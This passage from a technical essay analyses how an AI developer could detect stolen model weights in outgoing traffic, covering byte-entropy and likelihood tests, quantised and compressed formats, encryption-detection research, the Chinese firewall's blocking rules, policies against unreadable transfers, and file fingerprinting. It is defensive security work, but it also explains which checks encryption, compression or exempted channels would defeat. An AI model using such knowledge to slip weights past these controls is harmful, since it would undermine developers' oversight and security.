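An overall entropy of 6.2 bits per byte shows that the data isn't random, but many programs and database files have similar values. It is much more unusual for alternate bytes to have entropies of 2.6 and 8.0. These two figures average 5.3, so software that ignores byte position also misses about 0.9 bits of regularity per byte. For weights in FP32, a 32-bit format with the same 8-bit exponent and a longer mantissa, the software would have to compare every fourth byte.

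The order of the weights has little effect on how well their exponents compress. Hershcovitch and colleagues shuffled a model's parameters at random and found that the exponents compressed as well as before, to within 0.05%. Bravo and colleagues did find some dependence between neighbouring exponents, but coding them in pairs saved only 0.007 to 0.235 bits per exponent. The uneven distribution of exponent values is therefore present in any piece of the file. Cutting a shard into pieces, sending them out of order or leaving some out removes the header but barely changes the proportions of exponent values.

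### How many bytes a detector needs

A likelihood test shows how quickly the evidence builds up. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of a 16-bit value $x$ if the data are weights. In random noise, every value has probability $2^{-16}$. For a sample of $n$ values, the test adds up

$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 \frac{p(x_i)}{2^{-16}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl(16 + \log_2 p(x_i)\bigr).$$

Each extra bit in $S$ doubles the odds that the data are weights. If the data are Gaussian weights, the average of $-\log_2 p(x)$ is the entropy per value, so each value adds 16 − 10.46 = 5.54 bits to $S$ on average.

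With an alarm threshold of $t$ bits, random noise causes a false alarm in at most a fraction $2^{-t}$ of tests. For random noise, the average of $2^S$ is exactly 1, because multiplying each ratio by the chance that noise produces $x$ gives $p(x)$, and those probabilities add up to 1. A quantity that is never negative and averages 1 can reach $2^t$ at most a fraction $2^{-t}$ of the time. At a threshold of 40 bits, the false-alarm rate for noise is therefore at most about one in a trillion.

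Twenty values, or 40 bytes, are enough to pass this threshold. The score for Gaussian weights averages 111 bits with a standard deviation of about 6, so nearly every sample will score far above 40.

In practice, the scale of the weights is unknown, and the sample may start on a high byte or a low one. The detector can run the test with all 256 shifts of the exponent and both alignments, then average the likelihoods from these 512 versions. Averaging reduces the evidence by at most $\log_2 512 = 9$ bits, and two more values would more than make up for this. The limit on false alarms still holds.

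Assuming that weights are exactly Gaussian would be a more serious mistake. Real weights include occasional large outliers, to which a Gaussian assigns almost no probability, so a single outlier could outweigh the evidence from thousands of typical weights. Zhu and colleagues calculated that coding numbers from a heavy-tailed power-law distribution as if they were Gaussian takes about 80 million bits per exponent. Coding Gaussian numbers with the power-law model takes only 0.09 bits more per exponent than coding them with the correct model. The heavy-tailed model is therefore the safer choice for a detector.

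To reduce the work of inspection, a proxy could read 4 KB from each transfer instead of the whole file, and would still get more than 11,000 bits of evidence from plain BF16 weights. It should probably sample several parts of the file, in case the beginning isn't weights.

Plain BF16 weights are easy to tell from noise. If every innocent transfer were noise, the 40-bit threshold would cause at most one false alarm in about 3,000 years on a network that makes a million transfers a day. But innocent transfers aren't noise. Text is still fairly easy to tell from weights, because the top bit of an ordinary English text byte is always 0. Text read as BF16 therefore produces no negative numbers, whereas about half of all weights are negative. Other arrays of numbers are much harder to tell from weights.

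### Other data with the same pattern

Training produces several kinds of data that look almost exactly like weights. One is momentum, a running average of recent updates that some training methods store for every weight. In Zhu and colleagues' small training run, momentum compressed slightly less well than the weights at first. From step 1,500 onwards, the two had the same compression ratio to four decimal places. (Their method has a fixed storage budget, so the match is partly a limit of the method, but the exponents clearly cluster in both.)

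Gradients, which training uses to adjust each weight, can compress further than the weights themselves, but mostly in one layer. Hershcovitch and colleagues fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa and found that its gradients compressed to 47% of their original size, its optimizer data (which includes quantities like momentum) to 54%, and its weights to about 66%. Most of the difference came from the layer that holds one vector for each token, presumably because each batch of text uses only some of the tokens and leaves the other gradients at zero. In the other layers, gradients and optimizer data compressed to around 66%, like the weights, so a detector that sampled one of these layers could hardly tell them from weights by how well they compress.

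Activations, the intermediate results that a model computes as it processes text, vary more than weights. Zhu and colleagues measured exponent entropies from 0.63 to 3.91 bits in five groups of activations from Nemotron-H-8B. In the group with the lowest entropy, 93% of the values were exactly zero, which would be very unusual for ordinary weights. Key-value caches store intermediate results for text the model has already processed. In *Lossless Compression of Neural Network Components*, Heilper and Singer (2025) found that the exponents in BF16 caches often compressed to under 20% of their size, compared with about a third for the exponents in weights.

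The proof that explains the clustering also applies to data that doesn't come from AI training. Embeddings, the lists of numbers that search systems use to represent documents, should usually cluster in the same way. So should many scientific measurements and simulation results, if they are stored in BF16 or a similar format. An AI company that sells embeddings may send them to customers all day.

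A few other features could help:

- **Neighbouring values.** Temperatures at nearby points on a weather map are similar, while neighbouring weights are nearly independent. The detector could compress a sample, shuffle it, and compress it again. A smooth scientific array should compress noticeably worse after shuffling, and weights should hardly change.
- **Zeros.** A large share of exact zeros suggests activations or some gradients. It could also come from a model whose developers deliberately removed many weights.
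- **Repeating structure.** A language model typically consists of dozens of layers with tensors of the same shapes, and short arrays of scaling factors often separate the large matrices. Over a long enough stretch of traffic, the statistics should change in a repeating pattern. Embeddings from a search system wouldn't normally do this. Gradients and momentum would, because they have the same shapes as the weights.

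The compression studies don't show how well detection would work. They weren't designed to produce a detector, and they don't report a false-alarm rate for distinguishing weights from other tensors. A developer could measure that rate fairly easily, since it already has plenty of weights, gradients, activations and embeddings to test on.

The precision a detector needs depends on where it runs. On a server that stores weights and sends out little data, an alarm that can't distinguish momentum from weights is good enough, since the developer wouldn't want to lose either. On a network where researchers exchange scientific data with universities, the same alarm could be nearly useless.

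### Weights in 8-bit and 4-bit formats

Quantisation removes much of the redundancy. The common 8-bit floating-point format has 1 sign bit, 4 exponent bits and 3 mantissa bits. Its exponent still carries roughly 2.5 bits of information but occupies 4 bits instead of 8, so the redundancy falls from about 5.5 bits per weight to about 1.5.

Measured savings are slightly smaller than that. Yang and colleagues compressed five 8-bit language models by 9.8% to 14.8% without loss. DeepSeek-R1, an open model with 671 billion parameters, shrank from 623 GB to 530 GB, or about 6.8 bits per weight. Heilper and Singer write that their 8-bit files shrank to between 55% and 70% of their original size, but the sizes they list for a Llama 3 model work out to 83%, or 6.6 bits per weight. The second figure is much closer to Yang and colleagues' results.

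A 4-bit weight is only a code from 0 to 15, so everything depends on how the quantiser assigns the codes. A typical integer method takes a group of 128 weights, finds the smallest and the largest, and divides the range between them into 15 equal steps. It then stores the nearest of the 16 levels for each weight, along with a scale for the group. Sanyal, Datta and Chinchali (2026), in *LazyWeights*, give an approximate formula for the entropy of the codes:

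$$H \approx h(w) - \log_2 \Delta ,$$

where $\Delta$ is the size of a step and $h(w)$ measures how spread out the weights are. For Gaussian weights with standard deviation $\sigma$, $h(w)$ is $2.05 + \log_2 \sigma$. The range of 128 such weights averages about $5.19\sigma$, so each step is about $0.346\sigma$ and

$$H \approx 2.05 - \log_2 0.346 \approx 3.58 \text{ bits},$$

or 89% of the 4 bits. This agrees well with measurements. Hershcovitch and colleagues found that models from two popular quantisation methods, GPTQ and AWQ, compressed to between 85% and 91% of their size. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Shannon Bound with Lossless LLM Weight Compression*, put AWQ files at 1.1 to 1.3 times their entropy, which implies 3.1 to 3.6 bits per 4-bit code.

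Smaller groups use the codes more evenly, because each group has its own scale and fewer outliers to stretch it. With groups of 32, the same calculation gives 3.90 bits. That probably explains why Hershcovitch and colleagues couldn't compress the GGUF models they tried, because llama.cpp fits the codes to small blocks of weights, as Sanyal and colleagues describe. They changed the quantiser to use wider steps and share them between blocks, which let them shrink the codes by 6.2% to 20.7%.

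Tan and colleagues report a very different result for a plain 4-bit integer format, only 0.6 to 1.0 bits of entropy per weight, probably because this format has no separate scale for each small group of weights. If one scale has to cover a whole tensor whose largest weight is $20\sigma$, each step is about $2.9\sigma$, 85% of the weights round to zero, and the entropy is about 0.8 bits. Such a file would be very easy to spot, but the model would probably work badly, so a thief is unlikely to send one.

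NF4, another 4-bit format, is designed to use each of its 16 codes about equally often. *Towards Green AI* (2026) describes the quantiser, which divides the weights into blocks of, for example, 64, rescales each block, and assigns every weight to the nearest of 16 levels, which are closer together near zero. Equal use would give 4 bits of entropy per code and leave nothing for this kind of test to find. In practice, use is slightly uneven because the largest of 64 Gaussian weights is typically about $2.6\sigma$ from zero, further out than the levels are spaced for. At that scale, the two outermost codes each occur about 1.3% of the time instead of 6.25%, and the entropy is about 3.9 bits. These figures are calculated for ideal Gaussian weights, and real NF4 files may differ a little.

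Applying the same likelihood test to every format makes the comparison fair. The figure for 8-bit floating point comes from the measured compression of DeepSeek-R1, and the others assume Gaussian weights. The last column gives averages, so a real detector would read several times as much data to be safe.

| Format | Information per weight | Redundancy per byte | Bytes for 40 bits of evidence against noise |
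|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 10.5 of 16 bits | 2.8 bits | 15 |
| 8-bit floating point | 6.8 of 8 bits | 1.2 bits | 34 |
| 4-bit integers, groups of 128 | 3.6 of 4 bits | 0.8 bits | 48 |
| NF4, blocks of 64 | 3.9 of 4 bits | 0.3 bits | 140 |
| 4-bit integers, groups of 32 | 3.9 of 4 bits | 0.2 bits | 210 |

Even the most evenly coded of these files differs from noise within a few hundred bytes, and a shard contains billions. The second of the four test files, the 4-bit copy, therefore doesn't pass for random data any more than the plain one does. (Lossless compression and encryption remove nearly all of this redundancy, which makes the other two copies much harder.)

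A non-random byte distribution is much weaker evidence of model weights for a 4-bit file than for a BF16 file. The 4-bit codes, packed two to a byte, have an entropy of about 7.2 to 7.8 bits per byte. Many images, videos and documents are in or near that range, and 4-bit weights have no contrast between odd and even bytes to distinguish them. A detector that flagged everything slightly below 8 bits per byte would flag much of ordinary traffic.

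A detector could instead examine the two halves of each byte, each of which holds the 4-bit code for one weight. Neighbouring weights are nearly independent, so the frequency of each byte value should be close to the product of the frequencies of its two codes. If one code occurs 9% of the time, a byte containing it twice should occur about 0.8% of the time. Few other file types are likely to have half-bytes that are unevenly distributed but nearly independent, although this would also need testing on real traffic.

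The scales may distinguish weights from random data better than the codes do. Heilper and Singer examined a copy of DeepSeek-R1 in NVFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format from the chip maker NVIDIA. They thought the codes looked close to random, but they describe only one way of regrouping the bits. The scales, which are 8-bit numbers and make up about 10% of the file, compressed to 55% of their size. This shrinks the whole file by nearly 5%, or roughly 0.4 bits per byte, a larger reduction than NF4's codes provide.

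To use the scales, a detector has to find them. Some formats store them in separate tensors, where they form a long run of skewed bytes. Others place them among the codes at regular intervals. In one of llama.cpp's simpler 4-bit formats, each 2-byte scale comes just before 16 bytes of codes, so counting bytes by position would reveal the pattern with a period of 18 instead of 2. The detector would have to try the period of every format it is meant to recognise, and a developer that uses its own internal format would have to add that format's period itself.

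## Compressed and encrypted weights

A detector recognises unencrypted weights by their redundancy, which compression removes. A thief might compress the file just to shorten the upload, without intending to disguise it. But Fan and colleagues calculate that lossless compression can shrink BF16 weights by a factor of about 1.5 at best.

A common method is a Huffman code, which gives short codes to frequent values and long codes to rare ones. In Gaussian weights, the three most common exponents cover 76% of the values, and each gets a 2-bit code. The next most common gets 3 bits, the three after that get 5 bits each, and the rest get longer codes. The average is about 2.58 bits per exponent instead of 8, close to the theoretical minimum of 2.55. The sign and mantissa still take 8 bits together.

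The codes are packed without gaps, so the code for a given exponent can start at different positions within a byte. A detector that compares odd and even bytes therefore won't find the contrast that reveals plain BF16 weights.

### What compression leaves behind

Compression uses no secret key, so anyone with the right program can undo it. A zip file starts with the letters "PK" and a gzip file with the bytes 1F 8B. A proxy that recognises the format can expand the file and test the result for weights. If a careless employee zips a checkpoint before uploading it, this should work nearly as well as inspecting the plain file, provided the proxy has enough computing power to expand terabytes of data.

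A piece from the middle of a compressed file is harder to decode. It has no header, and because the codes vary in length, a decoder can't find where each one starts. Fan and colleagues note that programs that decode several parts of a file in parallel need extra data to find valid starting points. A complete file in an unfamiliar format poses the same difficulty. Some weaker traces may still survive.

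One is the code table, which lists the code for each exponent. The compressor usually stores a table with each tensor or block so that the receiver can decode it. For weights, the table gives its shortest codes to a few neighbouring exponents, which would be unusual for text or images. But the table takes up perhaps a hundred bytes in a block of many thousands, and finding it requires knowing the format.

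Another trace is a slight bias in the uncompressed bytes. The methods that Fan and colleagues review compress the exponents and typically store the sign and mantissa unchanged. In Gaussian weights, the first bit of the mantissa is 0 about 58% of the time.

That leaves 0.03 bits of redundancy in each byte of sign and mantissa. A likelihood test would need about 1,300 such bytes to collect 40 bits of evidence against noise, compared with 15 bytes for plain BF16, but 1,300 bytes is still a tiny part of a 5 GB shard. However, the bias is close to Benford's law, the tendency of many kinds of measurements to start with low digits, so compressed scientific data in the same layout would probably show it too.

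Some formats compress less so that they can be decoded faster, which leaves more redundancy for a detector to use. Fan and colleagues designed one for fast decoding on graphics processors. It gives every weight a 3-bit code, with seven codes for the most common exponents and one for all the others. Those 3 bits carry about 2.5 bits of information when the weights are Gaussian, so about half a bit per weight is redundant. A detector that knew the layout could collect 40 bits of evidence from roughly 110 bytes. A compressor that also modelled the mantissa would leave almost no redundancy.

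### The standard tests for randomness

Researchers who want to tell compressed from encrypted data usually work with fragments of a few kilobytes, because ransomware detectors and forensic tools often have access to no more than that. They assume that encrypted bytes are evenly distributed and compressed bytes slightly less so.

Byte entropy is the simplest measure, but it is imprecise on short fragments because a small sample of random data doesn't contain all 256 byte values equally often. A random fragment of 512 bytes scores about 7.6 bits per byte on average, and one of 8 KB scores about 7.98. A detector calibrated to a score of 8 for random data would wrongly classify the shorter fragment as having some structure.

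The chi-square test allows for the length. In a fragment of $L$ bytes, each value should occur $E = L/256$ times. If value $i$ actually occurs $N_i$ times, the score is

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{i=0}^{255} \frac{(N_i - E)^2}{E}.$$

Random data of any reasonable length scores about 255, with a standard deviation of about 23. For biased data, the excess over 255 grows in proportion to the length. The sign and mantissa bytes of Gaussian weights should score about 340 in a 2 KB fragment and 590 in an 8 KB fragment. The 8 KB score is nearly 15 standard deviations above the average for random data, so a detector is very unlikely to confuse the two at that length.

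Both tests ignore the order of the bytes. NIST's SP 800-22, a suite of 15 tests for random number generators, also covers properties such as runs and repeated sequences. HEDGE, a later method, combines three of the NIST tests with two versions of chi-square and accepts data as random only if it passes all five.

### EnCoD and its successor

In *ENCOD*, De Gaspari, Hitaj and colleagues (2020) compared these tests on 200 million fragments of 512 bytes to 8 KB. They compressed copies of each Wikipedia text file with zip, gzip or rar, and encrypted another copy with AES, the most widely used cipher for bulk data. They added PNG and JPEG images, MP3 audio and PDF documents.

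Entropy performed poorly. In 2 KB fragments, the scores for zip, rar, JPEG and MP3 overlapped with those for encrypted data, and only PNG was clearly separate. Chi-square was inaccurate at every length. The researchers attribute this to the test reducing the whole distribution of byte values to a single number, which loses the distribution's shape.

The EnCoD detector is a small neural network that takes the frequencies of all 256 byte values as input. A separate version was trained for each format on three million encrypted fragments and three million compressed ones. On 8 KB fragments, it distinguished zip and gzip data from encrypted data with up to 94% accuracy, and formats such as JPEG, MP3 and PDF with up to 100%. On 512-byte fragments, accuracy was 86%.

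EnCoD is also fast, taking about half a millisecond per fragment, compared with a tenth of a second for the NIST suite and nearly half a second for HEDGE. But a link of 10 gigabits per second carries about 150,000 fragments of 8 KB every second. Checking them all without batching would take about 70 copies of the detector running in parallel, so a proxy would probably batch them or check only a sample.

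The follow-up study, *Reliable Detection of Compressed and Encrypted Data* (De Gaspari, Hitaj and colleagues, 2021), used 400 million fragments and 16 formats, adding office documents, five video formats, and the compressors bz2 and xz. It reports overall accuracy of about 82% on 512-byte fragments and 92% on 8 KB fragments. These averages exclude xz, because none of the methods could tell xz data from encrypted data in fragments of up to 2 KB. At 8 KB, a version of EnCoD trained specifically on xz reached about 70%, where guessing would give 50%. The network also mistook many video fragments for encrypted data, and the modern formats H.264 and H.265 were particularly difficult.

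De Gaspari and colleagues suspect that there is a limit to what any method can learn from byte frequencies alone. They are probably right about short fragments. A stolen shard is much easier to classify, because a proxy can combine evidence from its roughly 600,000 fragments of 8 KB. Suppose a detector is right about 70% of individual fragments, as EnCoD was for xz. If its errors were independent and equally common for compressed and encrypted data, a majority vote over 101 fragments would be wrong only about once in 100,000 tries. Errors within one file may well be related, which would raise the error rate, but 101 fragments are less than 1 MB, and the proxy could use many more.

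Later detectors score somewhat higher. *Intermittent File Encryption in Ransomware (2025)* reviews methods that look at context as well as byte frequencies, and cites accuracies of up to 97% in identifying encrypted content within files. It also cites a figure above 99.5% for telling fully encrypted files from unencrypted ones, an easier task when many of the unencrypted files are not compressed. Compressed files are still hard to tell from encrypted ones. Microsoft's DOCX files, for instance, are zip archives and often look as random as ciphertext.

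None of this work was about weights. Correctly labelling a transfer "compressed" rules out encryption, but the transfer could still be a model, holiday photos or a software update. The zip, gzip and rar fragments in the EnCoD studies came from text, in which compressors find repeated phrases. Weights contain almost no repeated sequences, so their compressed form may have different biases. A developer could compress its own models and train a similar network to separate them from other compressed files, but EnCoD's accuracy doesn't predict how well that would work.

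### China's national firewall

The best-documented large deployment of a randomness test began in November 2021, when China's national firewall started to block traffic that looked encrypted from the first byte. TLS traffic doesn't look like this, because its handshake starts with readable fields. Wu, Sippe and colleagues worked out the firewall's rules by sending test data from servers in China to their own servers in the United States (*How the Great Firewall of China Detects and Blocks Fully Encrypted Traffic*, 2023).

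The researchers first sent packets that repeated a single byte value 100 times, and tried all 256 values. Only 40 values led to blocking, and each had exactly four of its eight bits set to 1. The other 30 values with four set bits all stand for printable characters. The researchers then sent shuffled strings with different proportions of set bits, and the firewall blocked those that averaged between 3.4 and 4.6 set bits per byte.

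Random data averages 4 set bits per byte. For samples of 50 random bytes, that average has a standard deviation of about 0.2, so the band catches about 99.7% of them. The test is crude but very fast, because a processor can count bits far more quickly than it can compute entropy.

The firewall examined only the first data packet that the client sent in each connection. Besides packets outside the band, it exempted those that met any of the following conditions:

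- the first six bytes were printable characters
- more than half of all the bytes were printable
- more than 20 printable bytes came in a row
- the opening bytes matched TLS or HTTP, the basic protocol of the web

Wu and colleagues estimated how often these rules would block innocent traffic by applying them to 1.7 billion connections at the University of Colorado Boulder in 2022, without actually blocking any. The rules would have blocked about 0.6%. Most of those connections probably weren't fully encrypted, since some opening sequences recurred hundreds of thousands of times, which would almost never happen with random data.

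The firewall's operators seem to have found even this rate too high for general use. Of 5.5 million internet addresses the researchers tested, 98% were unaffected. The blocking applied mainly to certain data centres that rent out servers, and even there it affected only about 26% of the connections that met the criteria. Wu and colleagues report that the blocking stopped on 15 March 2023, about 16 months after it began, but they don't establish why.

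### How the bit count treats weights

Plain BF16 weights would fail this test, even though they are far from random. Take Gaussian weights with a standard deviation of 0.02, a typical spread for a language model. Fan and colleagues derive the share of weights with the exponent $x$ from the area under the bell curve between two neighbouring powers of two, doubled to include negative weights:

$$P(x) = 2\,\bigl[\Phi(2^{x+1}/\sigma) - \Phi(2^{x}/\sigma)\bigr],$$

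where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation and $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard Gaussian distribution that lies below $z$. The most common exponent is −6, with 31.6% of the weights. BF16 stores it as 127 − 6 = 121, or 01111001 in binary, which has five set bits. The next most common is −7, with 26.1%, stored as 01111000, which has four.

Averaged over all exponents, the exponent field has 4.86 set bits. The sign adds 0.5, and the mantissa adds 3.33, slightly less than half of its 7 bits because low values are more common. The average per byte is

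$$\frac{0.5 + 4.86 + 3.33}{2} \approx 4.35,$$

which is well inside the band. Halving or doubling the spread of the weights only moves the result between about 4.35 and 4.45.

The exemptions for printable characters wouldn't help much either, because only about 40% of the bytes are printable. A complete safetensors file would usually get through, since its header is readable text and the firewall looked only at the first packet. A piece from the middle of a tensor, sent without TLS or HTTP, would look like ciphertext to the firewall.

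The same calculation gives these results for the other test files. The figures assume Gaussian weights, and the row for the compressed file covers only its sign and mantissa bytes.

| Test file | Set bits per byte | Entropy in bits per byte | Chi-square score for 8 KB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BF16 | 4.35 | 6.2 | over 100,000 |
| Quantised to 4 bits | 4.0 | 7.2 to 7.8 | thousands |
| Losslessly compressed | 3.8 | 7.97 | about 590 |
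| Encrypted | 4.0 | 8.0 | about 255 |

All four files have bit counts inside the firewall's band. The count ignores which bytes the ones come from, so a few very common byte values can produce the same total as an even spread. A byte histogram immediately distinguishes the plain and 4-bit files from ciphertext. With enough data, it can also distinguish the compressed file if the sign and mantissa bytes are in their own block. It can't distinguish the encrypted file from random data.

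### Why no content test recognises encrypted weights

If sound encryption produces output that no practical test can tell from random bytes, and the inspector doesn't have the key, then no test of the content, however good, can recognise encrypted weights.

Cryptographers define the first premise precisely. Let $D$ be any program that reads a file and either raises an alarm or doesn't. Let $E_k(W)$ be the weights encrypted under a random key $k$, and let $U$ be random bytes of the same length. Encryption is sound if, for every $D$ that could finish in a practical time,

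$$\bigl|\Pr[D(E_k(W)) \text{ alarms}] - \Pr[D(U) \text{ alarms}]\bigr| \le \varepsilon ,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is too small to matter. The same limit applies to any other file, such as an encrypted video $V$ of the same length. Both alarm rates are within $\varepsilon$ of the rate for random bytes, so they are within $2\varepsilon$ of each other:

$$\bigl|\Pr[D(E_k(W)) \text{ alarms}] - \Pr[D(E_k(V)) \text{ alarms}]\bigr| \le 2\varepsilon .$$

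A detector that catches 90% of encrypted models will therefore also flag 90% of encrypted videos, backups and medical records of the same size. It can be excellent at detecting encryption, but it can't distinguish encrypted weights from other encrypted data. This limit applies to every possible program, including neural networks not yet trained. Many encryption tools add a recognisable header, but the header identifies the tool rather than the contents.

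#### Could the encryption be weak?

Nobody has proved that any practical cipher meets the definition of sound encryption. AES is assumed to meet it because decades of attacks have failed to break it. Trying every key of AES-128, the version with the shortest key, would take about ten trillion years at a billion billion keys per second.

AI has recently become good at finding weaknesses in cryptography, so the assumption is worth checking again. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an improved attack on AES that its researchers found with an AI model. AES-128 scrambles each 16-byte block in ten rounds, and the attack works on a version with only seven. According to *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026), the attack needs about $2^{105}$ units of data, which is impossible to collect. If each unit is one block, the encrypted 2 TB file supplies only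 about $2^{37}$.

The cryptographer Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, considers it significant that the model found nothing stronger. He argues that symmetric ciphers like AES, which use the same key to encrypt and decrypt, offer little for an AI to exploit because they are long sequences of simple operations chosen to destroy any pattern. Public-key methods rest instead on clean mathematical problems, which someone might suddenly solve. Cook (2026), in *Cryptography in the Age of AI*, makes a similar distinction and writes that few people expect a mathematical breakthrough to threaten AES.

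In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies didn't name the algorithms, but they urged a faster move to NIST's post-quantum standards, which they say the weaknesses don't affect. Those standards replace public-key methods, so the weaknesses are probably in public-key cryptography. Breaking TLS key exchange would reveal little that an intercepting proxy doesn't already show. It wouldn't expose a file that a thief had encrypted with AES, unless the thief had protected the file's key with a vulnerable public-key method.

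The company has a more realistic chance if the thief makes a mistake. If the key comes from a short password, the company can try millions of likely passwords and check whether the result looks like weights. If the thief uses a home-made scheme that combines the file with a short repeating key, the byte statistics stay visible at intervals of the key's length. A company would catch some careless people this way, but standard encryption software doesn't use short repeating keys and makes weak passwords easy to avoid.

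#### Could the inspector get the key?

A monitoring agent on the sending machine can read the file before the thief encrypts it, or look for the key in the machine's memory while the encryption program is running. A proxy usually can't do either. The argument doesn't rule out these methods, since it only concerns an inspector who has just the ciphertext. In practice, both methods fail when the intruder controls the machine.

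The company can also arrange to hold the key in advance. If its backup system encrypts everything with keys from a central store, an inspector with access to that store can decrypt a backup and check its contents. A file labeled as a backup that doesn't decrypt with the company's key is then suspicious in itself. This works only for encryption that the company provides, but that may be most of the legitimate encryption on a server that holds weights.

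#### What encryption doesn't hide

The definition compares files of the same length, because encryption doesn't hide length. A thief can compress the weights before encrypting them, but an exact copy still takes up at least about 1.3 TB. The time and destination of the transfer also remain visible. A defender can use the length, time and destination to detect a theft, but not to show that the data is a model rather than a large backup.

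### Who may send unreadable data

A company can't inspect the contents of an encrypted file, but it can set a policy on which machines and people may send data it can't read. The inspection software then only has to check whether it can read each file, and block the file if it can't. It doesn't need to recognise weights inside ciphertext, or even tell ciphertext from compressed data.

Such a rule covers all four test files, at least when the thief sends them undisguised. The software reads the plain and 4-bit copies and tests them for weights. It expands the compressed copy and recognises it, or stops it if it can't be expanded. It stops the encrypted copy without identifying its contents. Weights hidden inside a readable file would still get through. DLP products also differ in how they handle files they can't scan.

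How much legitimate traffic a ban on unreadable data would block depends on how the company defines "unreadable". If the company doesn't intercept TLS, nearly all traffic is unreadable. On the Colorado campus, 89% of the traffic matched the firewall's rule for TLS, so a ban would have blocked most of the network's traffic. If the company does intercept TLS but bans everything with high entropy, it will block JPEG images, MP3 files, office documents and ordinary zip archives, because their entropy scores overlap with those of encrypted data. A ban is practical only if the software can open common formats and check them properly.

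Even then, some legitimate traffic will remain unreadable:

- **Backups.** Companies often encrypt these before sending them to an outside provider, and they can be as large as a model.
- **Password-protected archives.** Lawyers, accountants and hospitals use them to send confidential documents.
- **Protected media.** Films and music from commercial services often have a layer of encryption that only the licensed player can remove.
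- **Private connections.** Virtual private networks and encrypted messaging apps hide their contents from the proxy by design.

No study described here measured how much of a company's traffic falls into these groups. The 0.6% from the Colorado campus is a poor estimate because it counts connections rather than bytes, and a single backup can carry more data than a million small connections. It also leaves out encrypted files inside TLS, because the firewall's rules exempt TLS traffic from further checks. A developer could get a better figure by running its inspection software for a month in a mode that only records which files it couldn't open.

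De Gaspari and colleagues advise against automatically dropping traffic based on any single test they studied. That is sound advice for a whole company, where a false alarm might delay a contract or a patient's records. It is less persuasive for a server that stores weights. Such a server has little reason to send unreadable data except for backups, which can go to one known destination, encrypted with keys the company holds. Blocking all other unreadable traffic from it would rarely interrupt anyone's work.

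The operators of China's firewall also limited where they applied their test, but they did so because they had to police a whole country's connections. They chose the data centres where they expected the traffic they wanted to block. An AI developer can choose the machines where legitimate unreadable data is rare, and apply the rule to every connection those machines make. Researchers' laptops are a bad place to start, and it would be more practical to keep full copies of the weights off them.

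Every exception to the ban is a possible route for stealing weights. If only the backup service may send encrypted data, an intruder will try to take over that service, and a malicious insider may already run it. The company can reduce this risk by having different people manage the backup keys and the machines, and by regularly restoring a backup to check that it contains what it should.

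## Matching traffic against fingerprints of known weights

Statistical tests identify only the kind of data being sent, so they will flag an openly published model that an employee sends to a university as readily as the developer's own unreleased one. Fingerprints avoid this problem because they match only the developer's own files, but how much a file can change and still match depends on how the developer computes the fingerprints.

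### Hashing whole files

Comparing all traffic directly with 2 TB of weights would be slow, so detectors compare hashes. A hash function turns data of any length into a short value called a hash, which is 32 bytes for the widely used SHA-256. Identical files always produce the same hash, and different files almost never do, even if they differ by only one bit.

The developer hashes each of its 400 shards once and stores the hashes in a list that takes up less than 13 KB. The proxy then hashes every outgoing file and checks whether the result is in that list. *Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2025) reports hashing whole files at 6,503 MB per second on a 48-core server, about five times the capacity of a 10-gigabit-per-second link.

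*Content-based data leakage detection using extended fingerprinting* (Shapira, Shapira and Shabtai, 2013) points out that a whole-file hash detects only exact copies. That may still catch much careless copying. When Wang and colleagues hashed 5.7 million model files on Hugging Face, 21% were exact duplicates, often because users had re-uploaded someone else's model unchanged. But if the upload software splits a shard into 10 MB pieces, none of the pieces has the shard's hash, so the proxy has to reassemble the shard before checking it.

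### Hashing pieces of a file

To recognise part of a shard, the developer can divide the shard into blocks of about 4 KB and store a hash of each one. The simplest rule is to cut every 4,096 bytes, but then the blocks depend on where the cutting starts. The example below uses 12 bytes (six BF16 weights) and 4-byte blocks. The second column shows the same data with one extra byte, 00, in front.

| Rule | Original | Shifted by one byte |
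|---|---|---|
| Cut every 4 bytes | 40 3C 91 BC / 07 3D E2 3B / 5A BC 18 3C | 00 40 3C 91 / BC 07 3D E2 / 3B 5A BC 18 / 3C |
| Cut after each BC | 40 3C 91 BC / 07 3D E2 3B 5A BC / 18 3C | 00 40 3C 91 BC / 07 3D E2 3B 5A BC / 18 3C |

With fixed blocks, the extra byte changes every block, so nothing matches. Real traffic can easily shift data this way, since a web request puts its own text in front of the data and an uploaded piece can start anywhere in a shard. The other rule, content-defined chunking, cuts wherever a certain value occurs, so only the first piece changes and the other two still match. Backup systems use it to avoid storing the same data twice.

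Real chunking software hashes a short window of bytes, often 32, at every position in the file, rather than looking for a single byte value. It ends a chunk wherever the last $b$ bits of the hash match a fixed pattern. On random data this happens at a fraction $2^{-b}$ of positions, so 12 bits give chunks of about 4 KB on average.

Hashing each window from scratch would repeat nearly all the work, because neighbouring windows share all but one byte. A rolling hash avoids this. It treats the $k$ bytes in the window as the digits of a number in some base $B$. When the window moves forward by one byte, the software removes the oldest digit $c_1$, shifts the rest, and adds the new digit $c_{k+1}$:

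$$H' = (H - c_1 B^{k-1})\,B + c_{k+1}.$$

A three-digit window moving along 4729 in base 10 starts with the value 472. The next value is (472 − 400) × 10 + 9 = 729. Practical versions keep only a remainder, so the numbers stay small. Rabin fingerprints, a long-established type of rolling hash, apply the same idea to polynomials.

The choice of rolling hash considerably affects how fast a proxy can find chunk boundaries. In *Benchmarking Content-Defined Chunking Algorithms for Data Deduplication*, Gregoriadis, Balduf and colleagues (2026) measured speeds of 195 MiB per second with Rabin fingerprints, 652 with a simpler hash called Gear, and 1,820 with fixed blocks. A full 10-gigabit link carries about 1,190 MiB per second, so a proxy would need to run two copies of Gear in parallel, or six or seven of Rabin.

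These speeds don't include hashing the chunks. Wang and colleagues measured only 52 MB per second for a complete chunking system, which they attribute to the rolling hash and the need to process each file in sequence. A proxy that handles many connections at once could run faster by giving each connection its own processor core.

### Winnowing

The developer may not want to store a fingerprint for every part of a file. Keeping every hundredth hash would save space, but a one-byte shift would again change which hashes are kept. Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken solved this problem for plagiarism detection in *Winnowing* (2003).

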